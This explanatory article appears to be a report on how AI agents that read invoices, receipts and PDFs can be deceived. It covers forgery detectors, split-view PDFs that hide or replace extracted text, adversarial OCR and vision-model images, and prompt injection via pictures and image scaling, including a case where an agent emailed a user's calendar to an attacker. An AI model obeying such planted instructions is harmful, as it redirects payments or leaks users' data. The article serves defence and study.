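Resetting the detector's cut-off can partly fix this. In the cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, doing so with ten images of the right type closed 39% to 55% of the gap between the detector's actual performance and its best possible performance at any cut-off. A company that buys a detector should therefore tune it on its own documents, although it presumably needs some known forgeries to do so.

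Recompressing or resizing an image obscures the traces of alteration, as *ADCD-Net* (2025) points out, and office software routinely does both. *DocQT* (2026), which deals with insurance documents, argues that public test scores overstate how well detectors work because real files have been through many more compression settings than the training images. Even a correctly detected alteration doesn't prove fraud, since, as *DocQT* also notes, people alter documents for innocent reasons, such as highlighting a line or adding a watermark.

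Printing a document and photographing the copy causes a further problem, because the new picture has its own compression history and grain. A detector can instead look for signs that someone photographed or scanned a printed copy. But *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images* (2021) reports that this kind of detection got much worse when the printers and cameras differed from those in the training data. That result is old, and Zhao and colleagues left printed and rescanned forgeries out of their benchmark. Even a perfect test for rescanning would have limited value for receipts, because honest employees also photograph paper receipts.

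### Images that AI made

When AI generates the whole page, there may be no border between old and new pixels for a detector to find. Another group of detectors looks for the faint patterns that image generators leave behind. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested nine such detectors in *Beyond Natural Images*, using 17 sets of documents that included receipts, invoices and exam papers. Half of the images in each set were real, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 70.2%.

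The average covers a wide range of scores. That same detector, PROBE, scored 99.5% on pages generated by the model Seedream 4.5 and 51.2% on pages generated by GPT-Image-2. Results were worst on born-digital documents, which have never been on paper, like most emailed invoices. When the researchers edited some of these with Google's Nano Banana 2, none of the nine detectors scored above 51.1%, and one scored 17.5%.

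Most of these detectors had been trained on photographs of people, objects and landscapes. Fu and colleagues found that the evidence a detector can use on a page is concentrated around dense text, with little in the blank areas. They trained their own detector on documents and focused it on the densest text, which raised the average to 85.3%. It scored 83.9% on GPT-Image-2 pages, where most of the others had performed at about chance, but exactly 50% on the born-digital documents edited with Nano Banana 2.

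A detector that is excellent on forgeries like those it was trained on can be useless on forgeries from a new generator. Light compression can also make a detector useless. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which many older detectors fell to nearly 50% after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 95 out of 100, which few people would notice. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document forgery, calls the difference between test results and performance in real use the "Reality Gap".

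A newer approach is to have a vision-language model reason about the page and explain what looks wrong. *DocShield* (2026) reports an F1 score of 79.8% for such a system on a collection it hadn't trained on, against 56.4% for GPT-4o. F1 penalises both missed forgeries and false alarms. This is a real improvement, but GPT-4o is an old model, and Zhao and colleagues describe the collection as pictures of shopfronts and signs, not scanned documents. DocShield also takes about 35 seconds to process a high-resolution image, so one machine would need about 40 days to check 100,000 single-page invoices.

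### Why most alarms are wrong

The earlier problem of a filter whose alerts were nearly all false also affects forgery detectors, even ones far better than most of these. If 50 of 100,000 invoices are forged, a detector that catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of honest invoices gives 45 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

45 ÷ (45 + 1,000) ≈ 4.3%.

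The 90% is the share of forged invoices that are flagged, but the person who handles an alarm wants to know what share of flagged invoices are forged. The two shares differ greatly when forgery is rare. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. Its fourth row uses figures from a smaller test by Fu and colleagues, in which the best detector caught 59.4% of AI-made documents when set to flag 5% of real ones.

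| Forged, out of 100,000 | Forgeries caught | Honest documents flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 50 | 59.4% | 5% | 30 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

Cutting the detector's false positive rate by a factor of ten would make its alarms much more reliable, whereas catching every forgery would barely help. The same detector is much more useful where forgery is common. A lender that sees false papers in one application out of twenty could take most alarms seriously.

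The detector is useful even though only 4% of the invoices it flags are forged. Overall, one invoice in 2,000 was forged, compared with about one in 23 of the flagged invoices and about one in 20,000 of the rest. If a clerk paid $36 an hour spent ten minutes phoning the supplier about each flagged invoice, the calls would cost about $6,300. If the 45 forgeries among them were for $4,800 each, the calls would save $216,000.

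This calculation holds only if the ten-minute check shows whether the invoice is genuine. A phone call to a number already on file usually would. Rereading the same page probably wouldn't, judging by the loan reviewers, and neither would having another agent reread it. An outside check is therefore still necessary, though a detector can help select which invoices get one.

The example also assumes that false alarms occur at random, which they probably don't. If one supplier's billing software saves images in an unusual way, the detector may flag that supplier every month. The obvious remedy is to exempt the supplier, but that would also exempt a criminal who copies one of its invoices.

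### Signatures, credentials and watermarks

A company can ask for evidence that a document is genuine instead of looking for evidence that it is false. The oldest method is the digital signature. The sender's software computes a short code from the file's contents and locks it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the signed contents has changed. A certificate from a trusted issuer links the public key to a name.

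A valid signature therefore proves only that someone with the key signed this exact content. Someone else may have obtained the signer's key, or the signer may have lied. The certificate must also name the actual supplier, because a criminal can register a company under a very similar name and sign valid invoices as that company. A missing signature proves very little, because many honest suppliers have never signed an invoice.

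Software that checks PDF signatures can fail even when the mathematics is sound. The format allows additions to a signed file, for example so that a second person can sign it, and the software has to distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones. In *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (2019), Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues found ways to make 21 of 22 desktop PDF programs show an altered document as validly signed. *Shadow Attacks* (2021), by Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, describes an attack in which the attacker prepares a document before an honest person signs it and changes what it displays afterwards. The attack worked on 16 of 29 programs.

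Both teams told the software makers about the flaws, so these counts describe old versions. The weakness still matters for agents, because an agent that only extracts text from a PDF may never check the signature. One that does check it also needs to confirm that the signature covers the text it reads, which is not guaranteed in a split-view document.

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history. Under C2PA, an open standard that camera and software companies support, a device or program can attach a record of how it made a picture and what someone later changed. An insurer could learn that a photograph of a dented car came from a particular camera and that nobody had edited it since. The record wouldn't show when the dent happened, or whether the camera was pointing at a car or at a picture of one. The insurer also can't treat a photograph without credentials as suspicious,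 because many cameras don't produce them and a screenshot or an upload to a website often removes them.

Some image generators add a watermark to their pictures, a pattern that people can't see but the right detector can find. Google's SynthID is a well-known example. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's AI made or edited at least part of the image. This is useful for a restaurant receipt, because restaurants don't normally produce receipts with image generators. It is less useful for an invoice, because an honest supplier may have used AI to design the logo. Finding no watermark means little, because heavy editing can damage a watermark and a forger can use one of the many generators that don't add one.

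### Genuine senders and false claims

Legitimate services sometimes send emails that contain text written by criminals. Cofense's *Trusted, Signed, Still Malicious* describes criminals who open accounts with such services and enter their own text where the service will copy it into an email. In one example, Zoom generated the email and the criminals redirected it to their targets, so an agent that trusted every message from Zoom would have trusted it.

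In 2024, an Australian construction firm paid a A$900,000 invoice sent from its supplier's genuine email address. According to ICAEW, criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the bank details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money. Checking the sender's address would have made the firm more confident in the payment, and if the supplier's system signed invoices automatically, it might have signed this one too.

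ICAEW's Ian Pay expects electronic invoicing, in which the buyer's and supplier's systems exchange invoices directly, to "essentially" eradicate the risk from AI-generated fakes. It should make it harder for an outsider to pass off an invoice made with an image generator. It would be less effective against criminals who already have access to the supplier's system, and it wouldn't stop a supplier from lying. For example, a business that pledges the same invoice to three lenders could put a valid signature on all three copies.

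## How can a PDF show one text to a person and another to a machine?

A person and an agent may read different words in the same PDF, even if it is validly signed. A PDF viewer draws the page by one process and a text extractor recovers the words by another, so a sender can create a split-view document, in which the displayed words differ from the extracted ones.

### Drawing a page and extracting its text

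A PDF page is mostly a set of drawing instructions. To show the letter R, the file gives a code, a font and a position, and the viewer software draws whatever shape the font holds for that code. The software doesn't need to identify the shape as an R, because the person reading the page will recognise it.

To get the letter itself, an extractor takes the same code and looks elsewhere in the file for the character it stands for. If that information is missing, the extractor uses other clues, which vary from one extractor to another. Kirkpatrick of Adobe, passing on an answer from the company's PDF experts, confirms that the drawing instructions aren't necessarily connected directly to characters.

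This separation helps people search and copy text in unusual fonts, and it helps software read pages aloud to blind people. ISO 32000, the international standard for PDF, therefore doesn't require the extracted text to match the displayed page. Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that nobody was feeding PDFs to language models when the standard was written, and that the companies doing so now still don't enforce a match.

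The standard doesn't define a reading order for extracted text either. The manual for a PDF toolkit, Apryse's *Extracting text from a PDF on Server/Desktop*, warns that a typical file doesn't represent sentences, paragraphs or tables, so each vendor's software has to work out the order. The PDF Association, the format's industry body, gives the example of a page that visibly contains the phrase "final check". Most search tools can't find it because the file stores the words in a different order from the one a person reads.

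The text stored in a PDF can also be wrong by accident. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* tested AI transcription of a long PDF, traced errors to the file's own text, and concluded that reading an image of the page can be more faithful. These accidental mismatches make malicious ones harder to detect, because a mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack.

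### Four ways to split an invoice

"Extraction gap" is Liu and Ming's term for a specific way that extracted text can differ from the displayed page. They found 25 and sorted them into four families. The $4,800 invoice can illustrate all four, although their test files were not invoices. Suppose the invoice displays the supplier's usual bank account, ending in 4471.

Three gaps belong to the family of replaced meanings, in which the extractor reads different text from what the viewer draws. The agent receives the criminal's account number where the page shows the supplier's. The file replaces visible text instead of adding hidden text, so a filter that looks for hidden sentences finds nothing.

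Invisible text is the largest family, with 11 gaps. The file contains words that a person can't see on the page but that many extractors still return. The agent might receive the usual account number followed by a hidden notice that the supplier has changed banks. If the invisible words are an instruction, the file is also a prompt injection, whether or not the model follows it.

When a PDF's reading order is changed, the extracted text contains the same words as the page but in a different sequence. Invoices depend heavily on layout because a figure means little without its label. If the extractor puts last month's balance next to the words "amount due", the agent may pay the wrong sum.

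The last eight gaps are font decoding errors. The file describes its fonts incompletely. The viewer can still draw the page correctly, but the extractor has to guess the characters. Depending on the extractor, the account ending in 4471 might reach the agent with its digits rearranged, or as nonsense.

A clerk who checks the displayed page may help the attack. If the agent flags the extracted account number as unfamiliar, she will see the usual number on the page and may conclude that the software made a mistake. If she approves the invoice and the system pays the extracted account, the money goes to the criminal. To catch this, she would need to see the extracted number beside the page.

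### Soundness and completeness

Some differences between the page and the extracted text are harmless, such as a missing page number. Liu and Ming therefore state their security property in terms of claims that matter. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in document D, and let Xₑ(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e produces from it. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the correct result of the task. The text an agent receives should satisfy two conditions:

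- Soundness: Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: Xₑ(D) omits no material claim that is in V(D).

If V\*(D) and Xₑ\*(D) are the material claims in each set, and the visible page doesn't contradict itself, the conditions become

Xₑ\*(D) ⊆ V\*(D) for soundness, and V\*(D) ⊆ Xₑ\*(D) for completeness,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If both hold, the person and the agent have the same material claims.

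A replaced account number violates both soundness and completeness, because the extracted text gains a false account number and loses the true one. An invisible line about a change of bank violates only soundness. If the page has "duplicate, do not pay" printed across the top and the extractor drops those words, only completeness fails, and the company may pay twice.

What counts as material depends on the task. The supplier's phone number doesn't affect a payment, but it becomes material if the agent copies it into the supplier's record, where a clerk may later use it to check a change of bank account. The conditions also depend on the extractor. A PDF can satisfy both conditions with one company's software and violate both with another's, so nobody can certify that a file is safe for every agent.

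### Sixteen tools and seven services

To find the gaps, Liu and Ming had a language model go through a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and suggest places where software might reasonably disagree. They treated its suggestions as hypotheses, then generated 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF tools. The tools disagreed on 154 groups, and in 72 of these the disagreement affected the extracted text. Many had the same cause, and merging them left the 25 gaps. The list isn't complete, but 14 of the gaps had no close counterpart in the earlier research that Liu and Ming surveyed.

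The researchers then put a harmless marker into a one-page file for each gap and ran the files through 16 processing tools. Ten of the tools both display pages and extract text, so the researchers could compare the text each one extracted with the page it displayed. Adobe Acrobat did best, but the two still differed for 9 of the 25 gaps. In PDFium, an open-source engine that the Chrome browser uses, they differed for 22. Every gap worked on at least one tool.

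The last stage tested seven commercial AI services through their official APIs, using ordinary tasks such as summarising a short news article or answering a question in the document's exact words. In one file, the page showed the review code LARK-27, but the extracted text had three more characters at the end of the code. An attack on a summary counted as a success only if the model reported the false text as part of the document without warning the user about hidden text.

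All seven services were exposed, Gemini 3 to the fewest gaps (12) and GPT-5.4 to the most (21). Liu and Ming counted a gap if an attack using it worked at least once in ten tries. A stricter rule would have changed little. Attacks worked at least once in 169 combinations of gap, service and type of task, and at least eight times out of ten in 161 of them.

A model can also invent a wrong answer without any attack, so the researchers removed the gap from each file and kept the visible page and the question the same. No model produced the false claim or answer in 1,260 of these control runs, which is strong evidence that the gaps caused the errors.

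The study did not test an agent that could make payments, and its documents were short and artificial. It used models available in March 2026, and vendors have since released several newer ones, so the exact counts are probably out of date. A better model would not necessarily have lowered them.

### Why the ingestion software matters more than the model

Liu and Ming found that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were all exposed to the same 15 gaps, though the models differ a lot in ability. Sending a file to a model by a different route, however, often changed the result. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps worked through each route.

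| Model | Vendor's API | Another company's cloud | Vendor's web chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | Not compared | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | Not compared | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | Not compared | 0 (one-page files) |

Each route uses its own software to turn a PDF into something a model can read, so the same model can receive the false account number through one route and the true one through another. Running a model on the company's own computers doesn't avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing this, passed on the false text for 16 and 17 of the gaps, respectively.

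According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, Anthropic's *PDF support* and Google's *Document understanding*, all three companies' APIs give the model both the extracted text of a PDF and images of its pages. If they worked this way in March, the models often had the true answer in the image and still gave the false one from the text. The images may have been poor, though, since OpenAI's default for models before GPT-5.6 is to send them at low detail. Liu and Ming's prompts also did not ask the models to compare the two versions, and supplying both is evidently not enough to make a model check one against the other.

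Newer evidence comes from Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which can also show one text to a person and another to a machine. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) used an Excel invoice that stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays it as $1,000 because the cell shows figures in thousands. Li gave the text from a common extractor to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 and asked for the total due. All three answered 1,000,000 in all ten trials. When Li gave them text that matched the displayed page, they were right every time.

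Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the total against the individual items. The items added up to the total because the extractor had returned them without their display format too. The check was sensible, but it couldn't reveal an error that affected every number in the same way.

Li also tested the October 2026 versions of eight complete products with five attacks on Office files. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials, and each product was vulnerable to at least one. They succeeded in 80% of trials on Claude's chat assistant and 24% on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For Google's products, the rates were 100% for the Gemini assistant and 22% for the coding agent Antigravity, which used a smaller model than Claude Code. These percentages are rough because Li used only a few documents for each attack, but the differences between each company's assistant and its coding agent are large.

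The two more resistant coding agents usually opened the file and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extractor. This complicates the claim that the model doesn't matter, because an agent that chooses its own tools also chooses how carefully to read. Li found something similar in Notion, a document application that lets users pick a model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text and were misled every time. Grok 4.6 also had a vision-language model look at the displayed page and was never misled. A company can't count on an agent to make such checks every time unless the company's software requires them.

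### Filters for hidden text

The obvious defence is to delete text that a person couldn't see. OpenDataLoader, an extractor designed for AI systems, has filters for this. In Liu and Ming's tests, it removed the text in three of the 11 invisible-text gaps and let it through in the other eight. It also let through cases of replaced meaning and changed reading order, which contain no invisible words to delete.

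The filtering in Kimi K2.6's service removed most invisible paragraphs but often missed a few invisible characters within a visible line. A few characters are enough to change an account number, though missing them might be acceptable in a system that summarises reports.

OpenAI's ingestion software appears to have improved in the same limited way. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 gaps, down from 21 for GPT-5.4, and the three that stopped working all made text invisible. Replaced meanings and most of the font decoding errors still worked. A vendor can keep fixing individual gaps, but a new extractor that follows the standard may reopen them.

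### Reading the page as a picture

A more thorough defence is to ignore the stored text. The software renders each page as an image, as a viewer would, and the model or OCR reads only that image. Text that exists only for extractors then never reaches the agent. Software can still misread an image, including one that an attacker has altered for that purpose, but the attacker has to use something on the page.

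Gemini 3's web chat apparently switched to extracted text for long documents, and it gave the user no sign of this. None of the 25 gaps worked on one-page files. Liu and Ming added harmless pages in front of the attack, and the gaps still failed at 40 and 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them worked, including every gap involving replaced meanings or invisible text.

Liu and Ming suspect the reason is cost, because reading images takes more work as the number of pages grows. They did not find the exact length at which the behaviour changed, and Google may have altered it since. An invoice rarely runs to 120 pages, but a loan file or an insurance claim with medical records easily can. A company that builds its own system can avoid the silent switch by sending a person any document that is too long to render.

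It also has to render file types other than PDF. OpenAI and Google supply only extracted text for Word documents sent through their APIs, so the model gets no page image. OpenAI recommends converting such files to PDF when charts and diagrams matter. This would also give the model an image of the text, though it would presumably still receive the extracted version.

### Scanning the structure and comparing the texts

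Liu and Ming's own defence is a scanner that searches a PDF for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, without rendering anything or looking for particular words. On 4,722 academic papers, it took under 0.3 seconds per file on average, while rendering the pages and reading them with OCR took over 20. For 10,000 files a month, that is less than an hour of computer time compared with about 56 hours. Most invoices are much shorter than academic papers, so they should take less time to render, and many companies can afford 56 hours of computer time anyway.

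The scanner's false alarm rate varies with the type of file. Liu and Ming ran it on the academic papers and on 5,000 PDFs from the web, treating them all as benign. The table shows the share of files it flagged for each family.

| Family | Web PDFs flagged | Academic papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced meanings | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Invisible text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Changed reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
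| Font decoding errors | 0.24% | 6.81% |

The 6.81% alarm rate has an explanation other than attacks, because many academics write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that often produces fonts with incomplete information. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these alarms and found no attacks. The rate could be quite different for invoices, which have their own quirks.

These alarms take up less staff time than a forgery detector's false alarms, because a computer can investigate them. At the web rates, the scanner would flag at most 271 of 10,000 honest files. Rendering those and comparing the result with the extracted text would take about an hour and a half at 20 seconds each, and a clerk would see only the files with a real difference. Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner this way, to choose files for a closer check rather than to block them. The academic reviewers of their paper noted that the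 scanner's rules are rigid, so a company can't choose to accept more false alarms to catch more attacks.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with a hidden instruction. Many of the benign files closely matched malicious ones, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising a template. Their best detector combined evidence from the file's structure with the extracted text. PromptGuard, an existing detector from Meta, caught 25% of the malicious files. It received only the extracted text, which no longer showed that the instructions had been invisible on the page.

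The project also shows how easily a detector can get a misleading score. A simple model that used only the words got a perfect score, but partly by recognising markers left by the program that made the test files. The combined detector had no access to those markers, but it was still weak on some hiding methods that weren't in its training data. For one of them, it scored the malicious file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

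PhantomLint, a tool built by Murray (2025), compares the text a machine extracts with the text visible on the page. It searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to an AI, such as a request for a positive review. For each one, it renders that part of the page as an image and reads it with OCR. Any suspicious words in the extracted text but missing from the image must have been hidden, so the tool doesn't have to check for particular hiding methods. OCR can sometimes read text too faint for a person to notice, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

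| Tool | Attacks caught | Honest files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ming's scanner | All 25 gaps, each with a rule written for it | At most 2.7% of web PDFs and 10% of academic papers |
| Thienpreecha and Subramanian's detector | 971 of 973 | 78 of 1,946 (4.0%) |
| PhantomLint | All 113 real documents and 26 artificial ones | 3 of 3,257 (0.09%) |

The results aren't directly comparable because each team used its own test files. The scanner's perfect score shows that its rules work as intended, not that it would catch an unfamiliar attack. Thienpreecha and Subramanian made both the attacks and the honest files with their own software, and they don't claim that the detector would do as well on real documents, on scans or against an attacker who adapts. PhantomLint's test is the most realistic because people had put those 113 documents online with hidden instructions in them. But Murray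 found most of them by searching for typical phrases, some of which are also on the tool's list of suspicious wording. Hidden instructions with unusual wording would have been harder for Murray to find and for the tool to recognise.

PhantomLint keeps false alarms low by checking the image only where the wording looks like an instruction. A bank account number doesn't, so a split-view invoice with a replaced account number would probably pass. Checking all the text would catch the replaced number, and Wermelinger (2025), in *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, recommends rendering the page, reading it with OCR and comparing the result with the extracted text. But every OCR mistake would then look like a possible attack. PhantomLint's three false alarms all came from OCR errors near wording that resembled an instruction. PhantomLint is also slow, taking about 68 seconds per academic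 paper on a 2021 laptop.

A payables department could instead compare only the payee, the account number and the total. OCR mistakes elsewhere on the page wouldn't matter, and any mismatch in those fields would be worth having a person check.

For Office files, Li's tool Prism uses the format's rules to work out what a person would see, and renders only the parts those rules don't determine. It corrected all five original attacks and 28 others. When used as a checker, it flagged 5 of 193 benign files. Li notes that text too small to see could still get past the rules, and did not test whether rendering would catch it.

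An attacker can download PhantomLint and Liu and Ming's scanner and test a file against them before sending it. A scanner that relies on known structures can be evaded with a new one. Comparing the extracted text with the displayed page is harder to evade, because a split-view document works only if the two differ.

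## Can an image be altered so that a machine misreads it?

A company that renders every page and reads only the image avoids text hidden elsewhere in the file, but an attacker can still alter the image so that software reads it differently from a person. The most precise attacks of this kind have needed a copy of the model, and they often fail on a different one. Attackers need much less knowledge to put written instructions in an image or to exploit the way software shrinks it.

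### How software reads a picture of text

OCR software usually finds the text on a page, cuts it into lines and processes one line at a time. Older programs then split each line into characters, while newer ones run a neural network along the whole line. The network scores every possible character at each position, and the software outputs the most probable sequence. Neighbouring letters affect the scores, so the same speck of dirt may change how one word is read but not another.

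A vision-language model divides the page into small patches and converts them into lists of numbers. It then writes its answer piece by piece, scoring every possible next piece. It can report the total on an invoice without producing a transcript that other software could check.

In both cases, the scores depend on thousands of pixels. Suppose an imperceptible change to one pixel moves the score for a 9, relative to a 4, by 0.001, and someone changes 10,000 pixels. Random changes mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 0.1. If an attacker picks the direction of each change to favour the 9, the total is 10. A person still sees a slightly grainy 4. Real networks don't add up pixels this simply, but the example shows why a model that works well despite dust and poor scans can fail on changes designed to fool it.

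Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Let f(x) be the text that model f reads in image x, and let t be the correct text. In the definition given by Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, the altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ t,

where D measures how much the two images differ and ε is the largest difference allowed. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong text t′ and needs f(x′) = t′. The limit on size is meant to ensure that a person still sees the original text, but it is an imperfect substitute, since pictures of "hire" and "fire" differ by only a few pixels.

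A thief usually needs a targeted attack. If the agent reads nonsense on the $4,800 invoice, the invoice probably goes to a clerk as an exception. Changing the amount to $9,800 would only send more money to whoever owns the bank account on the page. To steal the payment while the page shows the supplier's usual account, the attacker has to make the agent read the whole account number as a different one. An employee claiming expenses has an easier task, because one wrong digit in the total is enough and the money already goes to the employee's own account. Unlike a forged receipt, the altered image would also show the true total to anyone who looked at it.

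### Early attacks on OCR

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program, with full knowledge of how it worked. They took 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, and altered a picture of one word in each pair so that Tesseract would read the other. This worked for 79% to 97% of the pairs, depending on the font. They also altered a picture of an email so that Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and a five-minute meeting as a 50-minute one.

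The altered pictures did not work on other OCR programs, or even on an older version of Tesseract. One of the other programs, OCRopus, first turns every pixel pure black or white, which removed nearly all of the alteration. An attacker also couldn't reuse an altered word in another document, because the surrounding words affected how Tesseract read it.

Printed text usually has a clean white background, where scattered grey specks look suspicious, so later researchers disguised the changes as visible watermarks, such as a faint word printed across the page. In *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) made the open-source program Calamari-OCR read the text they had chosen in 100% of cases. They too had full knowledge of the model, and they did not test whether the altered images fooled any other program.

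Two of the same researchers, Chen and Xu (2020), had tested this for an earlier version of the attack in *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*. They designed watermarks against a Chinese OCR model, which then read the chosen text in 53% to 61% of cases. Given the same images, Tesseract read the chosen text in at most 20% of cases but made some mistake in at least 88%, compared with only 17% for an ordinary watermark. The attack's ability to cause mistakes therefore transferred to a second program much better than its ability to produce the chosen text.

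All of these programs are old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current software. But causing a machine to misread an image has remained easier than choosing what it misreads the image as.

### Forged answers from vision-language models

In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two small models that answer questions about a document directly from its image. They used 1,000 invoice pages with five questions each, and they had complete access to the models and knew each question in advance. By making changes across the whole page, they got Pix2Struct to give the answer they chose nearly 100% of the time and Donut just under 80%. When they confined the changes to a small square in one corner, the attack still worked almost every time on Pix2Struct but less than 20% of the time on Donut.

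Answers to the other questions mostly stayed the same. This would suit a criminal who wanted to change one field on an invoice and leave the rest intact. But it also means that the criminal has to know which question the model will be asked. Forcing several answers at once was harder, and on Donut, success fell almost to zero with just two.

The forced answers were stock phrases such as "Retry" and "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues argue that the method would also work for sums of money, but they didn't test this. Both models read these invoices poorly even before the attack, averaging 51% and 41% on a measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The results show that this kind of forgery is possible, but a company today would probably use a much stronger model.

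In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that does not require knowing the question in advance. They altered a repeated watermark to disrupt the numbers a model calculates from the page, so that the model would be more likely to fail on any question about it. They tested the attack on small versions of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, which anyone can download. The table shows how often each model failed on questions it had answered correctly from the clean page.

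| Mark on the page | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial watermark | 96.8% | 71.9% |

The random noise was about as strong as the adversarial changes and covered the same pixels, so the damage came from the design of the changes, not their size. Fifteen volunteers rated the attacked pages, and in about 98% of ratings they judged all the original text readable, about the same as for pages with ordinary watermarks.

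A company can't reject every page with a watermark, because legitimate documents often have "confidential" or "draft" written across the page. But the attack only made the models fail; it didn't control what they answered. A criminal could use it to swamp a payables department with exceptions, but this evidence doesn't show that it could redirect a payment.

Han and colleagues needed full access to a model's vision component, the part that processes images, but the model did not always have to be the one under attack. The watermarks often also worked on other models in the same family, and on models from other families with the same type of vision component. If a company builds its system on a downloadable model, an attacker can therefore practise on that model, even if the company keeps the system itself private.

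An attacker who can only submit pictures and look at the resulting text has a harder job. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on DeepSeek-OCR in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*. None of the nine pages they completed met their threshold for success, which required the output to have almost nothing in common with the original text. They also failed to make the model output a text of their choice. Nine pages are too few to show that the model is safe, and the threshold was so strict that changing only one digit in an account number would have counted as a failed attack.

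### Written instructions in a picture

An attacker can exploit a model without making it misread an image, by including words that the model reads correctly and then obeys. This is prompt injection, and models obey such text for much the same reasons whether it arrives in an image or in a file's stored text. But the attacker can hide words in an image only to the extent that the model can still read them.

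*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) measured this trade-off by blending instructions into the background of photographs. With the best text-size setting, the attack worked in 303 of 800 attempts (38%), but it almost never worked when the text was small. When the text's colour was too close to the background, the model often failed to detect the instruction.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works, only that it reads text in pictures. The words can also survive treatment that would destroy carefully chosen pixel changes. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SceneTAP, in which misleading words that matched their surroundings still worked after being printed and rephotographed. An insurer could therefore receive a photograph of a damaged car with an instruction on a sign or label in the scene, and no trace of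 editing in the file.

Developers might eventually be able to reduce the influence of such text inside the model. As a first step towards such defences, *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) located the layers at which text in a picture starts to affect the output of several small models. These defences would be difficult to use on invoices, though, because the agent needs to read the text in the picture.

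### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many AI systems shrink large pictures before giving them to the model. The software calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones, some of which count much more than others. An attacker can use this to hide words in the large picture that become visible in the small one. The underlying effect is called aliasing.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes the security firm's image-scaling attack on Gemini CLI, a Google tool that people control by typing commands. A user gave the tool a harmless-looking picture. The shrunken version contained instructions, which the agent followed, emailing the user's calendar data to the attacker. The user had connected the tool to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approved every action automatically.

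The firm also got scaling attacks to work on Gemini's web chat, Google Assistant and Genspark, among other products. It gives no success rates, and Google may have changed its products since. The attackers didn't need the model, but they had to work out which method each product used to shrink images. They did this by sending it test patterns.

*Chameleon* (2025) reports an attack that adjusts the image according to the model's responses. It succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. Companies that estimate their own risk from published success rates can therefore greatly underestimate it if the tests used only fixed images.

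Of the attacks on images, this should be the easiest to prevent, because the company or its vendor controls the shrinking. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) also cites a defence that Quiring and colleagues designed for scaling attacks. If a system has to shrink pictures, Trail of Bits says it should always show the user the version the model receives. That doesn't help in straight-through processing, but automated checks can still use the shrunken version. A check on the original picture could miss the words.

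### Printing, compression and filters

Most pixel changes are easily lost when an image is printed and scanned. Song and Shmatikov found that changes strong enough to survive usually made the image so noisy that Tesseract returned no text. They did get Tesseract to misread one printed word, "superiority", as "inferiority" by designing the image with scanning in mind. The change was about five times as large as in a similar digital example.

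An emailed invoice may never be printed, so its pixels can reach the agent exactly as the attacker left them. A company could compress or blur every image before the agent reads it. Chen and Xu tried this against their watermarks, and the table gives the results for the basic version of their attack on the Chinese model.

| Treatment before reading | Model read the attacker's text | Model made any mistake |
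|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 61.4% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 46.2% | 55.1% |
| Light averaging blur | 47.5% | 51.3% |
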